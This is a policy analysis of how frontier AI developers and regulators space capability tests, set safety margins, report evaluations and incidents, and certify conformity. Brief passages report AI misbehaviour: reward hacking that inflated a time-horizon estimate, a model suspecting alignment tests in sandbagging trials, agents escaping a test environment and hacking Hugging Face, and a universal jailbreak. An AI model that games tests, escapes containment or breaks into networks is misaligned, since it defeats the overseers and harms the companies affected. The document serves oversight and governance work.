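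The guard band for compute is a factor rather than a number of points, because compute grows by multiplication. Suppose a developer forecasts that its models will reach a risk tier at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and such forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.6. To be 95% confident of testing before a model reaches the tier, the developer divides the forecast by 1.6^1.64, or about 2.2, and runs the full test before training has used 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer knows in advance how much compute it will use, so it can book the testers before training starts.

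A safety margin set in terms of compute is only as reliable as the link between compute and ability. That link was stronger when pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. A model could now gain enough ability during reinforcement learning to use up the whole margin while its total training compute barely increased.

The number of failed steps comes from testing the model itself, so it reflects ability gained by any method. In the 20-step example, a completion rate of 50% means an average of about 0.7 failed steps per task. A rule could require at least 1.4, so that the failure rate could halve before the next test without the completion rate rising above about 50%.

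Counting steps is also more precise for weak models. On 156 tasks, a model that fails a fifth of its steps would complete about two tasks and fail about 620 steps, and a trend is much easier to estimate from 620 events than from two. But the success rate for single steps can jump too, as the probability of a single correct token did in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments. Neither measure then gives much warning, and only closely spaced tests can limit how long the new ability goes unnoticed.

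### Two levels of testing in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice uses both repeated tests and safety margins. The European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

Measure 1.2 of that chapter provides for lighter evaluations at trigger points and a full assessment, at a minimum before release. The signatory chooses the trigger points and must justify them in its framework. The European Commission's text suggests defining them by time, training compute, development stage, user access, run-time computing or affordances (what the model can reach or control). Most of these correspond to the sources of new ability described earlier. User access adds another, because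 staff, outside testers and the public may each find uses that the previous group missed.

The Code calls for "appropriate" trigger points but doesn't specify how far apart they should be. One signatory could test at every doubling of compute and another at every tenfold increase, if each could justify its choice. Lighter evaluations don't have to meet the Code's requirements for rigour, elicitation and qualified staff. This makes them easy enough to repeat often, but a score from a test with weak elicitation needs a larger safety margin. Depending on the results, the signatory may have to broaden its assessment or begin a full one.

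In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It may reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate. It must repeat the process when conditions change, for example after further training or the addition of new tools, and normally every six months for its most capable models on the market.

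This arrangement may leave the most careful testing until late. If an ability appears early in training, the developer's staff and its AI agents may be able to use it for months before release, while only the lighter tests are available to detect it. Measure 4.2 forbids a signatory from continuing to develop or use a model whose risks it has found unacceptable, but the signatory has to discover the ability first.

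Training may also continue while testers work. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most full evaluations. Suppose a training run uses compute at a constant rate for 100 days, and testers receive a checkpoint on day 25. When they finish four weeks later, the model in training will have used more than twice as much compute as the one they tested. The margin therefore has to cover the length of the test as well as the interval between tests.

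### Risk tiers and margins in the Code

Measure 4.1 of the Code governs how a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, such as cyberattacks, the signatory must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then applies the tiers with a safety margin, which determines how close a model may come to the next tier before the developer has to act. The forecasts described earlier estimate when the model will reach that tier.

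The margin has to allow for the possibility that abilities will improve after the test, that the testers elicited them poorly, and that similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. The worked example includes allowances for all three. Attackers may also get around a model's safeguards. This needs a separate allowance because it affects how much of the model's ability they can use, rather than the ability itself. If a signatory cannot find a qualified outside evaluator, it must account for the extra uncertainty in its decision, which in practice should mean a wider margin.

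The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but sets no formula or confidence level. This flexibility is reasonable for risks as different as manipulation and biological weapons. But two signatories could obtain the same score and reach opposite decisions, and a developer could choose a margin after seeing the result. In metrology, assessors normally establish the decision rule beforehand. An AI standard could likewise require the developer to record, before testing begins, the limit, the confidence level, each allowance and the date of the next test.

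Measurement uncertainty also affects the Code's exemptions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the signatory must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. If the model qualifies, the signatory may skip the outside evaluation for that risk.

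Equal scores are weaker evidence of similar ability than they appear. If each score has a standard uncertainty of 4 points, the difference between them has a standard uncertainty of 5.7 points. To be 95% confident that the new model is at most 5 points better, a tester would need it to score at least 4.3 points lower than the old one. The Code also requires a sufficiently wide margin here, but no margin on these benchmarks would reveal an ability they don't measure.

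### How developers space their tests

Developers' first published safety frameworks mostly spaced tests by effective compute, a measure that treats better training methods as extra compute. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's, from September 2023, required them after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, these rules would mean six, three and two tests respectively. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests based on three-month intervals, to catch gains from fine-tuning.

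Anthropic based its safety margin on the interval between tests. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute needed for the dangerous ability, so that effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test without reaching the dangerous level. On the 20-step curve above, a sixfold margin would put the warning at a completion rate of about 18%, compared with a limit of 50%. This rule handled steep curves much better than a fixed margin in percentage points would have, but it depended on estimating effective compute, which is harder to measure than the number of operations.

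The fourfold rule no longer determines when Anthropic reports on risk. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, after finding it increasingly hard to tell when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which describe the models' abilities, threats and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also has rules on the scope and timing of these reports. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

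A calendar interval is easy to check and covers gains from every source, including better tools, but more can happen in six months when progress speeds up. By Cotra and Denain's figures, a six-month margin based on the earlier rate would have become about seven times too small when the fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss sped up in 2026.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before the company deploys a model internally, so Anthropic does not rely on the calendar alone. The report lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the greater transparency in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments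 that a company won't keep. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Other guidance leaves more of the timing to the developer. METR's sample framework (2025) provides for trigger points for lighter and full evaluations throughout development and deployment. The Frontier Model Forum lists factors that can affect the timing, including planned increases in model size and whether the developer can reverse a deployment. A company that can shut off access to a model could reasonably accept a smaller margin than one that publishes the model file and cannot recall the copies.

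A standard could combine these approaches by requiring a new test after a doubling of training compute, three months, a new stage of training, or a new tool, whichever comes first. If a light test showed a rise larger than the growth allowance, the developer would have to start a full assessment. This would require more tests than using any one trigger alone, but most would be automated.

### The proposed wait before a model helps build the next one

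Growth allowances based on past progress may be too small if a new model speeds up the research behind its successor. In the worked example, doubling the pace of progress would raise the growth allowance from 8 to 16 points and lower the highest passing result from 29.4% to 21.4%. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress can keep accelerating, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

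On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for legislation that include outside evaluators inside companies, testing and auditing, and "speed limits" on self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under the speed limits, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself.

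Fourteen days is half the four weeks that the Code suggests as a minimum for most full evaluations. Testers could start earlier on checkpoints, but they would not be testing the finished model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow two or three four-week evaluations in succession, so testers could investigate an unexpected ability after finding it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's commitment far too weak. He quotes the company as saying that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow before AI reached a critical level. The 14-day waits would then add only 84 days in total, while the proposed legal wait would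 add 360 to 540.

Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step and an experiment. He also rejects stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Häggström's total is a good measure of how little the commitment would slow progress overall. The length of each wait matters more for testing, because testers need time to find a new ability before the model begins to speed up research, and 14 days is probably too short for that.

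Anthropic also announced delays to its own models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas Parekh describes a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training the next model, from November to January. The two accounts are compatible. Pausing releases would give testers more time with a finished model before the public can use it, and delaying pre-training would give them more time before a stronger model exists.

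A fixed waiting period can still end before the testers have reached a conclusion. A standard could require a developer not to use a new model in capability research until 60 days have passed and a full assessment has shown that the model is below the limit by the required margin. The developer would then have a reason to provide the testers with staff and computing promptly, since a slow assessment would delay its own research.

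## What developers and evaluators must report

Most people who rely on a model's test results, such as regulators, customers and other laboratories, see only the report. They can learn little from a bare statement that a model completed 12% of a set of hacking tasks, because the model may have had one attempt at each task or fifty, and the testers may have counted its refusals as failures. If the next model scores 40%, readers without these details cannot tell whether the ability jumped or the testing changed.

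### The content of an evaluation report

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is part of a series by members of the International Network. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises outside organisations that test the most advanced models.

OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim a test is meant to support, because different claims need different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and lets it retry failed actions.

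| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The model can do a task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have |
| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses |
| The safeguards are strong enough | The strongest credible attack within a stated budget |

A test result that supports one claim can mislead readers who use it to support another. In OpenAI's hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed the earlier parts of a long session. A shared harness without that feature might still rank two models fairly but understate what both can do, so a safety assessor should not treat their scores as upper limits.

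The computing budget matters for the same reason. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget in one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound and reporting the expected cost of each success. Even a 5% success rate gives an attacker one success for about $400 if each attempt costs $20.

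ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 may be no better. But the difference between two models can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and score 83 and 91, which gives them overlapping intervals. If the second model answered correctly every question the first did, plus eight more, chance alone would produce a difference that one-sided less than 1% of the time. This comparison requires the results for each question, so evaluators should report them, at least to the regulator.

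A report should also identify any faulty runs, explain why each was excluded, and give the results with and without them. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If a risk tier began at 8 hours, the model's tier would depend on whether those runs were counted.

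A model can also score lower because a missing file makes a task unsolvable, or because it refuses the task or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. The scores alone would have looked more reassuring than the full evidence.

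The two texts overlap on the basics but leave out different things.

| Content of the report | ISED | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, tasks and scoring | Yes | Yes |
| Model version and settings | Yes | Yes |
| Harness and elicitation | Briefly | In detail |
| Computing budget and cost | No | Yes |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | Not in its list |
| Leaked test answers | Yes | Yes |
| Reward hacking and sandbagging | No | Yes |
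| Evaluator's conflicts of interest | Yes | No |
| Details to withhold, by audience | In detail | A general exception only |

ISED is also more specific about automated grading. If another AI model graded the answers, evaluators should give its version and prompt and explain how far people checked its grades. OpenAI omits conflicts of interest, which is a notable gap because these evaluators test its models. It asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. That is sensible, since many users will also use Codex, but evaluators should disclose who supplied the harness and the advice.

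A standard could combine both lists. An evaluator would then report the 12% result in roughly these terms. With safeguards off and given a command line and 5 million tokens per attempt, the model succeeded in 12% of 1,000 attempts across 100 tasks (95% interval 8% to 17%). It solved 31 tasks at least once, and its score was still rising as the token budget increased. The testers had removed nine successes that relied on leaked answers. A later evaluator could repeat that test, or at least see what had changed.

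### Model reports under the Code of Practice

In the EU, the Code of Practice turns much of this advice into a commitment. Under Commitment 7 of the European Commission's text, a signatory gives the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report covers how the signatory ran and scored its tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, what resources the testers had and, where applicable, how the model's scores compare with people's. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings.

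The list does not explicitly include confidence intervals or a count of faulty runs. But the Code elsewhere mentions statistical significance and inspection of records as ways to show that a test is valid, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for both the intervals and the count.

For unexpected abilities, the most useful part of the report is probably the signatory's explanation of why it considers the risks acceptable. The signatory must describe the safety margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. If it writes that the reasoning fails once anyone gets the model to complete more than 43% of the hacking tasks, a later result of 50% is a clear ground for updating the report. With a vaguer condition, such as "if capabilities change substantially", people could dispute whether an update was needed.

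Signatories may skip the usual six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A signatory that has not looked for new abilities may sincerely believe that nothing has changed. After an update, a signatory must give the AI Office access to the updated text within five business days of its management approving it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), an opinion article for Tech Policy Press.

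### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) binds developers above its compute threshold but requires much less detail about tests. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

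SB 53 does not require a summary to state the number of trials, the elicitation effort or the computing budget. A developer could probably comply by summarising its methods and reporting that the model stayed below its threshold, but nobody else could interpret or repeat the test from that information.

According to the advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to verify that developers keep their own commitments, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

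SB 53 relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence, which government bodies are supposed to check. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and co-authors write that the law takes this approach because AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. They consider the law a critical first step. But a year after it passed, they say California still has to choose how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

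On 18 November, California published recommendations that address part of this. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting.

### Incident reports and their thresholds

Commitment 9 of the Code and SB 53 both set deadlines for reporting incidents.

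| Incident | Rule | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Code | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Code | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Code | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Code | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | SB 53 | 24 hours |
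| Other critical safety incident | SB 53 | 15 days |

New York's RAISE Act has a 72-hour deadline, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when a signatory learns that its model was involved in the harm or reasonably suspects that the model caused it. The signatory must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. This analysis could show whether the model used an ability that earlier tests had missed.

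SB 53's narrow definition of an incident matters more than its deadlines. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model file that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

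These limits have already affected a case in California. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Lowering the compute threshold, as Anthropic proposes, would bring more models under the law but would not change what counts as an incident. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits this case much better because it includes cyberattacks and requires neither an injury nor a minimum loss.

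OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). California's attorney general has also sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A lawsuit can penalise a developer for an incident that the reporting rules missed, but only if the state learns of it some other way.

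### Following a surprise through the rules

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it has duties in both the EU and California. In its framework, the developer predicts that none of its models will reach the next risk tier for cyberattacks before 2029. That tier is defined as a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. The new model scores 28%, and the developer releases it in March.

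In May, a university team connects the model to a new debugging program, and the model completes 61% of the tasks. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, but nobody has modified this one. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the developer wrote its March report in good faith.

The Code covers the discovery by requiring a signatory to update its model report, and repeat the full risk assessment, if new evidence materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. But the signatory only has to do this within "a reasonable amount of time". If the assessment takes 20 business days, internal approval takes 10 and the signatory uses all 5 allowed for delivery, the AI Office will receive the update seven weeks after the discovery.

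In June, the developer's monitor stops an agent running on the model just before it enters a logistics company's network. Under the Code, this is a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can be a reason to update the model report, and a report on a later serious incident must include any connected pattern of near misses. But the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself. SB 53 would require a report only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way described above.

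In July, another agent gets into a different company's network and deletes records, causing $3 million in damage but no injuries. The developer must send the AI Office an initial report within five days. It does not have to report the incident to California, because the damage is far below $1 billion.

The forecast was also wrong by more than two years. The Code requires the developer to keep its framework up to date and to explain each change in a log, so the AI Office could compare the old date with the new one. But the developer does not have to report the size of the error or investigate its cause. SB 53 does not require forecasts, so it cannot reveal such an error. A duty to register forecasts would make the error visible in both the EU and California.

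A standard could fill most of these gaps by requiring developers to send a short notice within five business days of confirming a surprise. The notice would cover results outside a registered range, abilities that cross a risk tier after release, and near misses. It would list the model version, the tools involved and the tests that failed to detect the ability, and the developer would send its full analysis later. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because near misses are likely to be more common than serious incidents. If one dangerous event in 50 causes serious harm, a regulator told only about serious incidents will on average miss 49 warnings for each one it receives.

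The notices would be more useful if other developers could learn from them. Under the Code, a near miss involving a similar model is also a reason to update a model report, but a signatory may never hear about the near miss because the AI Office keeps what it receives confidential. In California, incident reports are exempt from the public-records law. From January 2027, the state must produce an annual summary of critical safety incidents, without names, but the summary would leave out any event that did not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

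Voluntary disclosure has worked faster. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that models had exceeded the intended limits in tests by two outside partners. Companies may be less open when an incident is more embarrassing or when only they know about it.

### How much to disclose

Those who favour detailed public reports want to compare developers and hold them to account, and general descriptions aren't enough for either purpose. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework gives every company the same questions so that readers can compare their answers. But in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answers on identifying and evaluating risks describe red-teaming, scorecards and partnerships without giving test scores. A reader could learn that OpenAI tests for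 dangerous abilities, but not whether its models are closer to having those abilities than another company's.

Developers and evaluators have three reasons to keep some details secret. First, some details are dangerous to publish. For example, British government testers found a single attack that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content in response to every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, and publishing it would have helped attackers. Second, published test questions can leak into training data, and ISED concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce this risk substantially. Third, a report can reveal trade secrets. The Code calls for signatories to tell the AI Office about scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. This information could give early warning of a jump in ability, but few companies would publish it.

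Under ISED's approach, the public gets enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more sensitive material, and the developer gets full details of any weakness. Similarly, signatories to the Code give the AI Office the model report with only the redactions required by national security law, and publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

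The arguments for secrecy apply to only part of a report. Developers have little reason to withhold the number of trials, the confidence interval or the way testers counted refusals, because an attacker learns almost nothing from these details and nobody can interpret the score without them. Developers have a much stronger case for keeping test items and successful attacks private, but they can still publish how long an attack took to find and whether they fixed the weakness.

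A newly discovered ability is harder to report because attackers can learn from the announcement what to try. The developer could inform the regulator at once and the public after adding safeguards. The Code has a comparable rule for outside evaluators who study released models. A signatory may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

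### A public taxonomy of testing choices

Even a complete report can present a debatable choice as a technical detail. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which counts refusals as successes in tests of what the model can do. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the model's ability rather than understating it, but the card does not distinguish it from an ordinary technical decision.

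The way testers count refusals can change a score substantially. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures, 53% if the testers leave them out and 65% if they count as successes. If the limit is 50%, whether the model passes depends on which of these rules the testers use.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such value judgements. Providers would explain what they decided at each point and why. They could still decide as they liked, but the AI Office could compare their decisions, notice outliers and challenge their reasons. The article's other examples of these judgements are OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic's decision not to give the British institute access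 to Mythos 5.1 before release.

For unexpected abilities, the list of choices to explain could include when to stop an open-ended search, how much to allow for weak elicitation and which surprising results to investigate. The Code already requires developers to give reasons for some choices, such as their criteria for acceptable risk, but lets them decide which others to explain.

The line between a value judgement and a technical problem is less clear than the proposal suggests. For example, testers can often avoid deciding how to count refusals by testing a version of the model without safeguards. A developer could also fill in every entry with vague prose, as the Hiroshima questionnaire allows. Fixed options would help, such as "counted as success", "counted as failure", "excluded" and "retested without safeguards". The list would also need an entry for unlisted choices, because new abilities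 may require decisions nobody has had to make before.

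## Who checks conformity, and how long a result stays valid

Even a complete report does not settle who decides whether the results meet the requirements, or how long that decision holds. For a bicycle helmet sold in the EU, an outside body decides, and its certificate can last five years. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) puts the interval between major releases of advanced AI models at roughly 110 days, so a five-year certificate would span about 16 releases. Many AI certificates don't cover anything relevant to the model's abilities, and shortening those would not help.

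### What an assessor can certify

An assessor can certify how an organisation manages its AI work, how a model performed on specified tests, or whether a written argument for the model's safety is sound.

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must show auditors that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, audits itself and corrects its mistakes. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know. Neither standard limits what a model may be able to do. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

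The European counterpart is EN 18286:2026, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission asked for this standard after finding ISO/IEC 42001 inconsistent with the AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that includes testing, risk management and monitoring after release. EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal.

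If a certified company's model suddenly becomes able to break into computer networks, the company's certificate is still accurate. The certificate gives customers reason to expect that someone at the company is responsible for dealing with such an ability if it is discovered, but little reason to expect that the company will discover it.

A certificate for measured properties is more specific. It might state that version 4.1 of a model, given a command line and 5 million tokens per attempt, completed no more than 26% of a set of hacking tasks. That is useful evidence about hacking, but it does not cover abilities that were not tested.

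The third option is to certify a safety case, a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. For example, a developer who claims that its model will not carry out a serious cyberattack can argue that the model lacks the ability, or that safeguards would stop an attack even if the model had it. Gomez and colleagues note that arguments from inability have so far justified a strong focus on testing models, but that this approach reaches its limits as models cross higher capability thresholds.

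The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability no longer holds once someone finds that the model has it. An argument based on safeguards can still hold when a model gains an ability nobody foresaw, because a model without a network connection cannot attack a bank, whatever it has learned. But the new ability may let the model defeat the safeguard, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated test environment in July 2026.

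| What the assessor certifies | What it implies about an unforeseen ability | How quickly it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Somebody has a duty to respond once the ability comes to light | Slowly |
| Measured properties | Nothing, unless one of the tests happens to reveal it | Quickly |
| Safety case | Safeguards may contain it, if they work regardless of what the model can do | When one of its assumptions fails |

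Gomez and colleagues rate how fast different audits lose their value. Audits of a model's behaviour lose it fastest, because prompting strategies, model architectures and ways of getting around safeguards keep changing. Audits of surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, last longer. Audits of governance last longest but reveal least about the model. Combining audits at all these levels costs the most but gives the most resilient assurance, because a control at one level can compensate for a failure at another.

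One practical advantage of a safety case is that somebody can keep checking its assumptions after the assessor has left, if the developer has written them down.

### ETSI's method, from legal requirement to conformity status

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes how to automate conformity checks. When it announced the document on 27 January, ETSI (2026) argued that one-time audits are no longer sufficient because AI systems change through updates, retraining and new data. The method is voluntary. ETSI designed it mainly to help providers of high-risk systems comply with the AI Act, which does not require continuous assessment.

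One of ETSI's worked examples is an assistant that summarises customer-support tickets and drafts replies. It might put a customer's name or phone number where it doesn't belong. The method deals with this risk as follows:

1. The provider collects the requirements that apply. Here they come from the AI Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and from the EU's data protection law. Where sources conflict, law outranks harmonised standards, which outrank industry practice and company policy.
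2. It sorts the requirements into broad qualities, in this case privacy and accountability, and lists the risks to each.
3. It turns each risk into a measurable requirement. No more than 0.5% of the assistant's outputs and log entries may contain personal data.
4. It sets up the measurement. Software scans logs and sampled outputs for names, email addresses and phone numbers every week, and again whenever the provider deploys a new version.
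5. The software compares the result with the limit and updates the conformity status. In the example, the leak rate is 0.3%, so the system is "conformant".
6. If a result exceeds its limit, the provider has to correct the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

In another of ETSI's examples, a program that forecasts a shop's sales must stay below 0.20 on an index of how much current data differ from the training data. When the index reaches 0.27, the program's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the provider gets about a week to retrain the model.

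The people who rely on the assessment approve the measurement plan before measurement starts, and again after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements. An outside certifier can also connect its own software to the results, and that software could automatically renew or revoke what ETSI calls a "living certificate". Weekly measurements would reveal a failure within days, whereas with annual audits it might go unnoticed for most of a year.

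Automated checks still need a safety margin. ETSI tells providers to document measurement uncertainty, but its example compares a measured leak rate of 0.3% directly with the 0.5% limit. If that rate came from three leaks in 1,000 outputs, the true rate could be as high as 0.78% at 95% confidence. At the same measured rate, the provider would need to check about 3,700 outputs to be 95% confident of meeting the limit.

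### An ability that has no metric

Suppose the provider of the ticket assistant switches to a stronger base model that can also write working attack software. The provider scans the new version, finds a leak rate of 0.3% and keeps its conformant status. Scanning hourly instead of weekly would not detect this new ability, because the scan measures only leaks.

One of ETSI's rules makes this problem worse. If a provider accepts a risk instead of reducing it, the risk drops out of the assessment. A provider might sensibly accept the risk of hacking because its present model is bad at hacking, and would then get no warning when the next model is good at it. Risks accepted for this reason should stay in the assessment, and the provider should repeat a quick test for them on every new version.

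The method could still pick up indirect signs. ETSI allows drift in the data, declining performance and security anomalies to trigger a new assessment, and it counts incident reports as evidence. If users discovered the assistant's hacking ability, their requests would change, and the drift index might register it. ETSI's example uses the Population Stability Index, which sorts data into categories and adds up the following quantity for each:

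(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If requests for attack software rise from 0.1% of all requests to 1%, the index is still only about 0.02, a tenth of the limit. It is good at detecting broad changes in how people use a system, but it can miss a large increase in a dangerous use that is rare.

Retraining the model on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, also carries a risk because it might give the model new abilities, and the provider would assess the retrained version with the same metrics as before.

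ETSI's method works better if the provider writes metrics for the search as well as for the system. These could include the hours of open-ended testing since the last update, the number of surprising results not yet investigated, and the number of newly confirmed abilities that still have no test. The status could then lapse if nobody had searched a new version within 30 days. A general capability score above the developer's registered forecast could trigger a further search. People would still have to do the searching, and software would check that they had done it.

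An outside certifier doesn't automatically fix the gap, because under ETSI's method the provider chooses the metrics and runs the measurements even if someone else issues the certificate. The certifier can question the choice of metrics, which is probably the most useful thing it can do about unexpected abilities.

### The Appia Foundation and reused evidence

Many companies build products on another company's model. ETSI lets such a company include its supplier's conformity status as one of its own measurements, which produces a "chain of assurance". The Appia Foundation, a new industry body, wants to make this kind of reuse normal across AI. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced Appia on 17 June. Appia's 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, manufacturers such as Siemens, companies that assess AI systems, and Armilla AI, which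 works on insuring such systems.

Appia is writing specifications in two layers. The Requirements and Guidance layer covers what a system must do and builds on standards from ISO, IEC and other bodies. The Assessment Enablement layer covers how to evaluate whether the system does it. The specifications are modular, so a company uses only those that apply to its part of the product. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes this as a missing layer that would let third parties check conformity and let institutions in different countries trust each other's work.

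Appia's most important feature here is what it calls evidence pass-through. Once a supplier has demonstrated conformity for the parts it controls, companies that build on them can rely on its evidence instead of repeating the tests. The Appia Foundation says that each party remains accountable for its own role and use, and that conformity is "a technical result, not a legal status".

Suppose a supplier tests version 4.1 of its base model, which completes 12% of a set of hacking tasks. A logistics company builds a software agent on the model. It reuses the supplier's test results for the model and tests only its own software. In March, the supplier releases version 4.2, which has unexpectedly become good at breaking into networks.

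Reusing the supplier's evidence works very well if the supplier retests the model and finds the ability. The supplier can then withdraw the evidence, and every customer can find out almost at once. Few of those customers could have run equally good tests themselves.

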